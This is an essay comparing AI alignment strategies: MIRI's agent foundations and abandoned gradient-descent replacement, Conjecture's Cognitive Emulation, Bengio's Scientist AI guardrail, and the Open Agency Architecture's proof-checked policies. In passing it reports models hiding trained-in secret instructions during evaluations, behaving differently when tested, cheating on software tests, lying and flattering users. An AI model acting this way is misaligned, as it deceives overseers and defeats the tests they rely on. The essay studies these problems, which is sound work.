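# Building a New, More Alignable Kind of AI or Aligning Deep Learning

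## Two strategies, and MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably try to do what their developers or users intend. Today's leading systems come from deep learning, in which developers train a large neural network on data and the network acquires abilities that no programmer spelled out. Some researchers think such systems are too opaque ever to be safe at high levels of ability, and that safety requires AI built on different, more transparent principles. Their approach is called the new-paradigm strategy here. Others expect deep learning to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, whatever anyone would prefer, so they want alignment research to start with deep learning. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named their approach prosaic alignment.

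In a simple case of training, a modeller predicts y from x with a straight line, y = ax + b, and looks for the values of the parameters a and b that minimize the squared error (y − (ax + b))² over the data. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* explains that this problem is so restricted that a computer can calculate the best a and b directly. Deep learning replaces the line with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with billions of parameters. No formula gives the best values, so developers search for them by gradient descent. They compute which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, move all the parameters a little in those directions, and repeat. Each step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, L is the error and η is the step size.

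The finished network is opaque because nobody chose its parameters for reasons that anyone could look up. An engineer can read every number and still not know why the network gives a particular answer. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares the problem to predicting a person's behavior from their DNA sequence, and adds that engineers know even less about how a model's numbers relate to its behavior.

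Proposals for a different kind of AI vary in what they change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted to replace the learning method, gradient descent. Cognitive Emulation, from the company Conjecture, changes the form of the AI's reasoning so that people can follow it. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI changes the training goal from acting in the world to explaining it. The Open Agency Architecture, from David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, requires an AI's proposal to pass a mathematical check before it leads to any action. MIRI's proposal was the most radical of the four and the first to end.

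### The case for a new paradigm

The argument for building a new kind of AI rests on three premises: training selects for behaviour rather than known goals; nobody can check an opaque system well enough to compensate for that; and fixes that work on weak systems will fail on strong ones.

Gradient descent responds only to a model's outputs, so if two internal mechanisms produce the same outputs on the training data, nothing in the procedure favours the one the developers intended. MIRI's standard illustration is biological evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, and it produced humans, who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, concluded from this that a blind search can reach general intelligence without any model of what it is doing, and that the resulting minds may pursue targets that merely correlated with the search's criterion.

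*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels to explain why evolution or training would instill a drive toward a correlate of its target instead of the target itself. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed would need the concepts of winter, food and breeding. Squirrels had to get through winters long before any of them could have had such a brain, and a bare urge to hoard was much easier for natural selection to find. The human taste for sugar likewise served as a proxy for nutrition, and worked well enough until people invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same thing in chatbots. When training rewards a model for users' approval, "help the user" and "get the user to press thumbs-up" fit the data equally well, and they take the flattery of recent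 models as a sign that those models learned to seek the thumbs-up.

Critics reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, as a breeder chooses which dogs to mate, and the essay *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeding wolves for good behaviour around people worked rather well. Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. It adjusts every parameter on every example instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and it produces networks that represent ideas such as human welfare, whereas no genome ever encoded the idea of genetic fitness. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, notes that evolution had no chance to penalise a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it.

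This seriously weakens the analogy, but it weakens the premise less. The essay on breeding concedes that a model can understand its developers' intentions without acting on them, and that a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog might not be aligned in any sense people would welcome. Yudkowsky and Soares also attribute models' flattery to a blind search, while their critic blames a badly chosen reward, since developers did train models to please. If the critic is right, better rewards will fix the flattery, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that better rewards will produce a less visible proxy.

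Unintended goals would matter less if developers could read a network's goals from its internals and discard the bad networks. MIRI's *The Problem*, an undated statement of the institute's position, says that developers cannot read them. It quotes Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on reverse-engineering networks, as saying in 2024 that it was "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from progress in his field that the problem was under control. Testing also has limits. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, recount an experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its circuit used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A test in simulation would never have revealed that solution, because a simulated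 board has only the features its designers thought relevant. A capable AI may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which a model with secret instructions from training kept them hidden during evaluations.

One answer is that checking can be imperfect and still useful. Monitoring and tests leave a gap between how aligned a model looks and how aligned it is, but the gap may be limited. However, developers retrain on whatever misbehaviour they find, and a developer who continues until none shows will end up with a model that looks aligned whether or not it is. Another objection seems to me harder for the new-paradigm side to answer. Opacity may come from the task, in which case it could affect every alternative to deep learning as well. An old-fashioned "naive Bayes" spam filter is legible because it reduces to a small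 table for each word, giving how often that word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Nobody has built anything as simple for recognising speech or objects in photographs. If a capable system has to contain the world's complexity somewhere, a cleaner learning method might produce one that is just as hard to read.

The remaining premise is that repeated trial and correction, which developers now use to make models behave, will not be enough as systems become more capable. MIRI argues that this method changes surface behaviour without instilling goals, that many of the serious problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, and that a failure with a superintelligent system may leave nobody to make the next correction. It also argues that the dangerous part cannot simply be removed, because the persistence a system needs to finish a long task also leads it to treat people as obstacles.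 Some writers add the "sharp left turn" argument. They say that evolution made brains, which then learned and invented far faster than evolution could improve them, and that training may similarly create an inner process whose abilities outpace training. Pope rejects this inference from the human case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

Experience since then partly favours the optimists. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike recalls that it was unclear beforehand whether alignment would survive the great expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful actions. Early models trained this way did misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Leike nonetheless thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. Evan Hubinger, who did alignment research at MIRI before he moved to Anthropic,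 calls most current models "pretty well aligned" in his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. So patches have worked better than the premise would suggest on systems whose mistakes people could still survive and correct. The premise was always about systems beyond that point, for which the evidence is indirect.

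Even if all three premises are true, they imply only that deep learning is dangerous, not that an alternative would work. MIRI set out to find an alternative to deep learning.

### Agent foundations

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that assumption, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such AI safe, or "Friendly". It still had some ambition to build the AI itself. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) records that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or something equivalent, as the builder. A compromise in the bylaws that year tasked the institute with implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals "as necessary". The post expresses the hope that this would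 not be necessary, and notes that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of being first.

The research agenda that Soares and Benya Fallenstein published in 2014 focused less on construction and more on theory. They wanted a formal understanding of why a system would behave well in situations it hadn't been tested in. This required knowing exactly what problem the system is meant to solve and why that particular system should be expected to solve it. Only the first part could be studied before the systems existed. Soares and Fallenstein compared the situation to chess before computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the idea of it is needed to explain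 why a practical chess program's shortcuts should work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that nobody had yet provided a comparable idea for general intelligence.

Their agenda had four main topics:

- **Realistic world-models.** The standard theory of ideal prediction, due to Ray Solomonoff, considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It assumes that the predictor stands outside the environment. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, and the theory does not cover that case.
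- **Decision theory.** What should an agent choose when its choice is logically bound up with other parts of the world, such as copies of itself or others who can predict it?
- **Logical uncertainty.** Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of its beliefs. A real one has to assign sensible odds to mathematical facts that it lacks the time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection.** An AI that designs its successor needs grounds for trusting a mind more intelligent than its own, whose actions it cannot work out in advance.

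None of this work was a design for an AI. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the problems would be worth solving whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred, which suited a time when many researchers expected such systems to take decades. MIRI hedged in July 2016 by announcing a further agenda in *New paper* (2016), on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and planned to spend about half of its research time on that agenda.

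Daniel Dewey led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders. In 2017 he published an assessment of agent foundations, after spending more than a hundred hours with colleagues trying to write down the case for it. He agreed with much of that case, including the claim that people should be very worried if they have no description of what an advanced AI is doing. But he put the chance that the work would apply to early advanced AI at only about 25 percent, with a question mark. He gave it a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems if it reached maturity while the field did little else. After allowing for the other research that would in fact go on, he lowered this to about 10 percent, which he called the figure relevant to decisions.

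Dewey's main reason was the lack of a track record. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI had helped anyone to predict, explain or fix a real one, although AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, had been available for years. He also noted that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the approach. He was roughly 75 percent confident that it was a better bet to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Such a system could work without a perfect grasp of human values, because even a vague grasp is enough to know that the user does not want to be killed, and a system that is roughly right will ask before it acts. Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, because hardly anyone else would do the work and he might be wrong.

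In a public reply, Soares said he did not expect AGI code to need a literal proof of safety, or most serious flaws to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system would not work at all, or would be so plainly misaligned that its makers would notice but be unable to fix it in time. He feared choices that look small early in a design and cause serious problems later. His example was the decision in the early 1970s that the programming language C would mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades afterwards. He said AIXI had mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that Bayes, Shannon and Turing were better examples of what basic theory can do.

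Dewey said that much of his remaining hope for agent foundations depended on the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017, but so far that has not happened.

### The 2017 programme and its end

By then MIRI had already begun a different research programme, based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Fallenstein had started on a predecessor about three years before Soares described the programme in 2018. Soares named three themes but withheld the technical details. The most ambitious was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start for transparency and alignment, as an alternative to gradient descent. Another was to find parts of thinking that are transparent as thinking, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The third was to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than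 any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment.

Beyond this, outsiders learned mainly about MIRI's tools. MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers. It often thought about that code in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies expressions by type and sets rules for combining them. These abstractions appealed to MIRI because they let people reason coherently about the systems they build. Working this way also let good engineers contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician.

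Soares wanted MIRI's new algorithms to be broadly applicable, like gradient descent, but he ruled out competing with machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. He said they would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. The wider field's experience suggests that finding such algorithms is difficult. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* lists many attempts to modify or replace standard training, including simulated evolution of network designs and learning rules modelled on biological neurons, and reports that mostly they do not work very well. Most of those attempts aimed at performance, however, and MIRI was willing to give up performance for understanding. It called its goal "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a topic without constantly and accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI hoped to eventually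 pass that understanding on to whoever was about to build AGI.

Along with the programme, MIRI adopted a policy of secrecy by default, under which most results would stay internal unless somebody specifically decided to release them. Soares worried that some alignment insights might hasten dangerous AI. He compared these to probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat but was central to how people discovered machine learning. He thought an insight more like interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, would be safe to publish because it would make errors visible without speeding anything up. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit, get outside criticism and show donors what they were paying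 for.

In its review of 2018, MIRI called its progress "steady and significant" but markedly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the ordinary difficulties of writing software. It had set out to add ten research staff by the end of 2019 and had so far added three, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett. Spending rose to about $3.75 million in 2018 and to more than $7.4 million in 2020, when some of the money went to moving staff during the pandemic. In December 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

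A year later MIRI gave up on the project. In the December 2020 update from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory. The cause matters for judging the new-paradigm strategy. If the execution was poor, a better team might still succeed, but a flaw in the theory might count against this one idea or a whole family of them. Because the technical work stayed private, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and a later group trying again could not easily learn what to avoid.

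Time was also a factor. Soares described alignment as a field working under a deadline, in which it is better to abandon a project that moves too slowly and take up one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. Being late was therefore enough for the programme to fail, even if its approach was right. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others went on to new experiments. The leadership was not persuaded by prosaic alignment. MIRI said that becoming pessimistic about its own research had not made it less pessimistic about everyone else's.

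After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI changed course in 2023 and put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand far better what they are doing. In a poll that autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI still expects that there are ways, in principle, to build AI without the defects of deep learning, but it considers this a long-term hope that is unrealistic for near-term systems.

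## Systems limited by design: Cognitive Emulation and Scientist AI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London company Conjecture in 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier helped start EleutherAI, a group that built some of the first openly available large language models. Conjecture was willing to keep using neural networks but wanted to reduce how much of a system's work happens inside a network that nobody understands.

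### Reasoning as people do

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture said it aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An aligned AGI would have to want the right things even if it were far more capable than its makers, whereas a bounded system only has to stay within limits that people can state in advance and rely on. Conjecture thought building bounded systems was a much simpler problem than aligning an AGI, and hoped these systems could then speed up alignment research.

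Conjecture wanted to limit AI systems by making them copy human reasoning. A chess program, for example, would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A strong human player notices that a knight is pinned or a king exposed, looks a few moves ahead along the promising lines, and can usually explain the choice afterwards. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays far better than any person, but it judges positions with a network trained by playing against itself, and it does not explain its moves. A system that reasoned like a human player would also make human mistakes, so a coach could predict roughly where it would go wrong.

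Cognitive emulation is easily confused with whole brain emulation, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer. People who consider whole brain emulation safe trust the copying process, since a faithful copy of a decent person should act as that person would, but the copy would still be a black box. Conjecture wanted a system that people could understand directly. Each step of reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided that it did what a person's reasoning would do and nothing else happened hidden in the background. Conjecture modeled this approach on Rust, a programming language that rules out certain memory errors except in passages the programmer has marked "unsafe". Its engineers would similarly keep the parts that nobody understood, which the company called "Magic", to a minimum and label each one.

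Ordinary chatbots are human-like in a weaker sense. They learned from human writing and produce similar text, but the computation behind it may be nothing like human thinking. In *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Conjecture complained that users of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could not tell when an answer was wrong and were stuck if the model failed. A Cognitive Emulation system would work through a procedure that its users could read and edit. Language models would perform some steps, but Conjecture meant to use them "sparingly" and train them for specific tasks. It ruled out autonomous agents, ever-larger models, and using gradient descent to learn a complete policy for acting.

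Conjecture gave two reasons why human-like limits should make a system predictable. First, developers using ordinary training can forecast how a model's error will fall as they add data and computing power, but not which abilities will appear. People discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Developers therefore cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. Second, laws and workplaces were built around human abilities, and people have long experience of where human thinking works and where it fails. Conjecture's proposed test was that it should be possible to replace the people in any scheme with Cognitive Emulation systems without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

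I think this argument has a gap. Conjecture noted that laws assume people are constrained by emotion, culture and self-preservation as well as by limited ability. But it also expected to remove most emotions, values and desires from its systems, so that they could take on whatever task a user set. If fear of prison and loyalty to colleagues help make people safe to employ, a system without them lacks those safeguards. Readers of the proposal raised the related problem that many copies of a human-level system, running much faster than people, could together do things no institution has ever had to handle, even if a person could have taken each step.

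### The cognitive software roadmap

Conjecture withheld most technical details in 2023, saying that other companies were racing to build AI as powerful as possible. Leahy and Alfour (2024) gave more detail in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*. They treated safety as a software engineering problem and retold a former employee's account of the Oracle database, whose code is so tangled that its engineers have to run millions of tests whenever they change a line. They considered AI development worse, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one piece of code by itself, while nobody knows how to do that with a piece of a neural network.

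Conjecture planned to build its systems from "tactics", small programs that mix ordinary code with calls to a language model. It started with infrastructure, because its researchers had lost more time to servers, databases and logins than to failed ideas. Its platform, Tactics, handled these chores, so a developer could put a tactic into use with one line of code. For example, one line asked a model to name a fluffy mammal and stored the answer.

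The next phase was CTAC, a programming language inspired by a language for writing proof strategies in the proof assistant Coq. In that language, a programmer can tell the computer to try a strategy and restore the proof if it fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted equally simple commands for controlling language models. One command might pick the tactic that best suits a situation, and another might examine the program's recent steps and halt it until a person had taken a look. They also hoped to track uncertainty throughout a program and to distil a record of past work into a new tactic. They described CTAC as an early proof of concept, still far from complete.

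A useful system would need a large library of tactics. This third phase was modelled on Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs, called skills, and reusing them in later ones. Voyager stored what it learned in code that people could read, so they could review a skill before it ran, watch it running, or study the record afterwards. However, the library deteriorated as it grew. Early skills had sensible purposes, such as crafting a chest, but later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A library of thousands of skills like that would be baffling, even if people could read each one. Leahy and Alfour regarded this as the main problem of the phase and proposed better debugging tools, measures of complexity and stricter rules for how programs fit together.

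None of these measures makes the underlying language model less opaque. The fourth phase was meant to do so through what Leahy and Alfour called deliberate teaching. Developers would add one piece of knowledge to a model, check what the model had learned from it and how that knowledge generalised, and undo the change if the result was unwanted. A model trained on code, for instance, should not pick up human psychology from the programmers' comments. Existing models already contain far too much unknown material for a complete record, so ideally developers would start from an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns but not on facts. Conjecture could not afford to build one, so it worked on predicting what existing models would learn from further training. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but called the research highly speculative.

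Cognitive Emulation itself came last. One milestone would be to capture mathematicians' proof techniques, which mostly spread by word of mouth, in a form that programs could reuse. Leahy and Alfour deferred their account of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it.

Dividing work into readable steps does not make it reliable. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, each step comes out right 99 percent of the time, and the steps fail independently. The whole task then succeeds about 67 percent of the time (0.99⁴⁰). To reach 99 percent overall, each step would have to be right about 99.975 percent of the time. Legibility helps because somebody can check the steps. If a check catches 90 percent of errors and the system repeats any step that fails it, the success rate rises to about 96 percent. But that calculation assumes that each retry is independent of the previous attempt and that the checker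 is not especially likely to miss the errors the worker makes. Neither assumption is safe if the same language model does both jobs. A readable record also shows only the input and output of each model call, so an engineer can find the faulty step without learning why the model got it wrong.

### Objections and outcome

Many readers of the 2023 proposal said it contained too little to assess and asked for a concrete line of research. One remarked that if anyone could simply follow the advice to build understandable, human-like systems, there would not be much of an alignment problem left. Conjecture gave a reason for withholding details, but this did not answer the objection, because readers still had no basis for trusting a method they had not seen described. The roadmap partly addressed this complaint by describing the company's tools and intentions in detail. However, it reported no experiment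 in which Conjecture predicted the limits of an assembled system and then showed that the system stayed within them.

Another complaint was that the work would be of little use to anyone else unless it fully succeeded. A small group can usually contribute parts that larger developers adopt, as Conjecture had tried to do with its earlier research on reading networks' internals. An unfinished Cognitive Emulation system is not obviously useful to a company training an ordinary model. A defender replied that researchers know so little about alignment that they should welcome unusual proposals, even ones that will probably fail. Tactics did give outsiders something they could use, though as a convenience for programmers.

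Some critics thought Conjecture's plan relied too little on neural networks, while others feared the networks that remained. The first group recalled that researchers had tried to build explicit reasoning before deep learning, and had got poor results until they used networks. Conjecture conceded part of this. It expected its path to AGI to be slower, and compared the difference to that between AlphaZero and Deep Blue, IBM's earlier chess computer, which took a great deal of specialised human work and was much weaker. To the second group, Conjecture replied that some networks were unavoidable and that engineers would keep track of where they were. This reply seems to me good for some uses of a network and poor for others. A model that can only sort an email into one of three folders cannot do much harm, however strange it is inside, but a model that writes the next tactic could do far more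 that nobody expects.

After the roadmap, Conjecture published tutorials on using Tactics to build a text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft. These show that the platform could run simple applications, but they do not test whether a system of human-level ability stays within its bounds. A grant titled "Cognitive Emulation: Our Path to Safeguarded AI", dated 2025 and credited to Conjecture, would connect the idea to ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives no names for that funding round, so it does not confirm the grant. The round paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals, and ARIA later cancelled the part of the programme they were bidding for. Even a confirmed grant would be evidence of interest in Cognitive Emulation rather than of a working system.

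In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had advised, which campaigns against developing superintelligence. It is unclear whether Conjecture still exists in some form and who holds its unpublished research. As with MIRI's programme, secrecy about the technical work makes it hard to tell whether the idea failed or the company ran out of time and money.

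### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, proposes a different limit. His Scientist AI could know far more than any person and reason in ways no person does, but it would have no goals of its own. Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues describe the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. They propose keeping the intelligence and removing as much of the other two as possible.

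Scientist AI also keeps neural networks and gradient descent but changes what developers train the network to do. A chatbot first learns to continue human text, and so to imitate writers who had aims and sometimes lied. Further training rewards it for giving answers that people like or for completing tasks. Developers would instead train a Scientist AI to explain its data, so it would treat a sentence on a website as an event with a cause. A company might call its product safe because the product is safe, or only because the company wants to sell it, and a good explanation has to weigh both possibilities.

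The design has two parts. One is a world model, which proposes theories T that could account for the data D and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

A theory gets more weight if it makes the data likely, P(D | T), and if it was plausible before the data were seen, P(T). This prior favours simpler theories. The other part answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. There are far too many possible theories to compute this average exactly, so a neural network would learn to approximate it.

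Considering several theories matters most when the system serves as a guardrail, one of its main intended uses. Suppose an AI agent proposes an action. The leading theory, with a weight of 90 percent, gives the action a 0.1 percent chance of causing serious harm. A rival theory, with a weight of 10 percent, gives it a 30 percent chance. A guardrail that blocks any action with more than a 1 percent chance of serious harm would allow this one if it relied on the leading theory alone, but would block it if it used the weighted average, which is about 3.1 percent.

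In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues had already given a proof for a more cautious version of this idea. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the largest product. In the example this is the rival theory, since 0.1 × 0.3 is greater than 0.9 × 0.001, so the guardrail would assume a 30 percent risk. The true theory's product cannot be larger than the selected theory's, so if the true theory has at least as much weight, it cannot predict more harm. With enough data of a suitable kind, the true theory does gain that weight, provided it was among the candidates. However, the proof applies to exact probabilities, and a trained network supplies only estimates.

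One objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carrying out that action and reporting what happened. Bengio and his colleagues accept this, but reply that somebody would have to build the loop on purpose, which makes it a problem of misuse for access controls and laws to address. Conjecture had likewise hoped to exchange the risk of misaligned systems for the risk of misused ones. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. People already have strong commercial reasons to build agents, so a non-agentic design protects the public only if the controls work or if the guardrail can restrain the agents that others build.

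A subtler worry is that a predictor might start to steer events without being asked to. A forecast of a bank run can cause one, and a system trained to have its forecasts come true could learn to favor self-fulfilling forecasts. The design is meant to prevent this by giving the system no reward for what happens after it answers. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. Training might still produce a network that predicts well but has a hidden aim, a problem MIRI raised about all gradient descent. Bengio answers that the training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, so more computing power should bring the network closer to it and leave less room for a hidden aim. This is a real advantage over rewarding a model for pleasing people. It is weaker as a guarantee, because any network developers can train will fall short of the ideal, and they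 would need a way to tell whether the remaining errors were harmless.

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the design with about $30 million from donors. He planned to start from openly available models and demonstrate the method at a modest scale, hoping to persuade governments, donors or AI companies to pay for a larger version. He has said that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. A small demonstration could therefore show that the training method works, but a Scientist AI would have to match the intelligence of the most capable agents to protect people from them.

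## Proving plans safe before they are carried out: the Open Agency Architecture and Safeguarded AI

David "davidad" Dalrymple wants the AI to supply a proof that its plan is safe. A simple program can check a proof that only a very capable system could have found, so the guardrail would not need to be as intelligent as the agent it monitors. Dalrymple described the idea in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The name comes from Eric Drexler, who argued in *The Open Agency Model* against merging planning, decision-making, execution and auditing into a single opaque process.

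### From world model to certificate

The work begins with a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the part of the world that a plan will affect. AI systems draft most of it, and people review the changes much as programmers review code. As evidence that people can review this much text, davidad cited Google's codebase, where he said at least three people had read each of several billion lines.

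People then agree on a specification, which states in the world model's terms which outcomes are acceptable. AI systems help them write it. Some of these systems look for outcomes that satisfy the current wording but that people would hate, so people can fix the wording before anything depends on it.

Another AI trains against the world model and proposes a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy comes with a certificate containing the information a proof checker needs to confirm that the policy meets the specification. If the checker accepts the policy, people still review the likely consequences and decide whether to go ahead.

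Neural networks can draft the world model, search for the proof and serve as the policy. Nobody has to understand or trust these networks, because the checker rejects any policy with a bad proof, whatever produced it. People still have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification. The checker is the easiest of these to trust, because it can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

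Davidad meant this as a stopgap to end the period in which one developer's AI could cause a global catastrophe, leaving the question of what AI should ultimately value for later. His plan assumed that people could understand a world model that was accurate enough, that meeting a limited list of measurable conditions would keep humanity safe, and that policies with proofs would be ready in time. He expected any false assumption to show up before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". He is right when no policy can pass the check, but his claim is less convincing when the world model leaves something out, because a dangerous policy could then pass.

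Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, placed the proposal in a wider family, which also includes Bengio's Scientist AI. The paper's 17 authors include Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They define a guaranteed safe AI as a system with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that together give a number for its safety. For a policy π, a set of world models M and a risk limit ε, the acceptance rule is:

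P(harm | π, m) ≤ ε for every m in M

The test rejects a policy if it is too dangerous in even one model, including a model that engineers consider unlikely. Scientist AI's guardrail can instead average over its theories according to their weights. Davidad wants a set of models because nobody can write one that is exactly right, and a larger set is more likely to contain a model close to reality. But a larger set also makes the test harder to pass. If M includes a model in which every power station fails at once, no policy for running the grid will be acceptable.

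### A worked example: balancing a power grid

Suppose a grid is safe as long as its frequency stays within 0.2 hertz of the target. Let x be the deviation from the target. In the world model, the AI's policy removes a fifth of the deviation every second, while changes in supply and demand add a disturbance d:

x(next) = 0.8x + d

Suppose also that d always lies between −0.02 and 0.02. The AI could offer the range from −0.1 to 0.1 as its certificate. If x is anywhere in that range, the next deviation is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1 in either direction, so it is in the range too. A grid that starts in the range therefore never leaves it and never reaches 0.2. The checker only has to confirm that the grid starts in the range and that this arithmetic is right, regardless of how a neural network came up with 0.1.

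Real disturbances have no such firm limit. If the world model gives a 0.01 percent chance that d goes beyond 0.02 at some point during the day, the same certificate shows that the chance of an unsafe frequency that day is at most 0.01 percent. With several world models, the AI would need such a bound for each.

None of this covers a failure that every model omits, such as a faulty sensor that reports a normal frequency while the real one drifts. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the models omit a failure that matters, and assume the worst whenever they do. The overall bound is then:

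0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1.01 percent

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the world model. Making the proof ten times stronger would lower the total risk only to about 1.00 percent, while halving the chance of an omission from the model would lower it to about 0.51 percent.

The gap also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a grid model with a 0.01 percent chance of being wrong each hour, that is about 98 percent over a week but only 42 percent over a year. They therefore suggest approving a system for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup controller ready.

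### Can a proof cover the real world?

Advocates often compare their approach to civil engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4 percent. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that engineers' models of structures produce estimates, not guarantees. He thought advocates of guaranteed safe AI were promising far more than estimates.

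Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only around 20 percent of the risk.

He argued that the most worrying uses of AI are even harder to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless, he said, would require simulating several years of its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading research group simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed starting measurements of a real one, and researchers at Google had spent years mapping just a millionth of one brain.

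One reader objected that Dickson had picked an impossible version of the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a simulation of the body. The objection is fair, but the paper also describes a hypothetical AI that verifies whether any given sequence stays below a limit on harmful uses. The synthesiser looks achievable and would stop someone from ordering a known virus, but it would not stop a capable AI from designing a new one.

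The paper's more general answer to the problem of modelling is that a world model can allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting everything, as long as the policy has to be safe across that range. Every safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model at least lets outsiders see and dispute them. The paper adds that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, that would show accurate models are possible.

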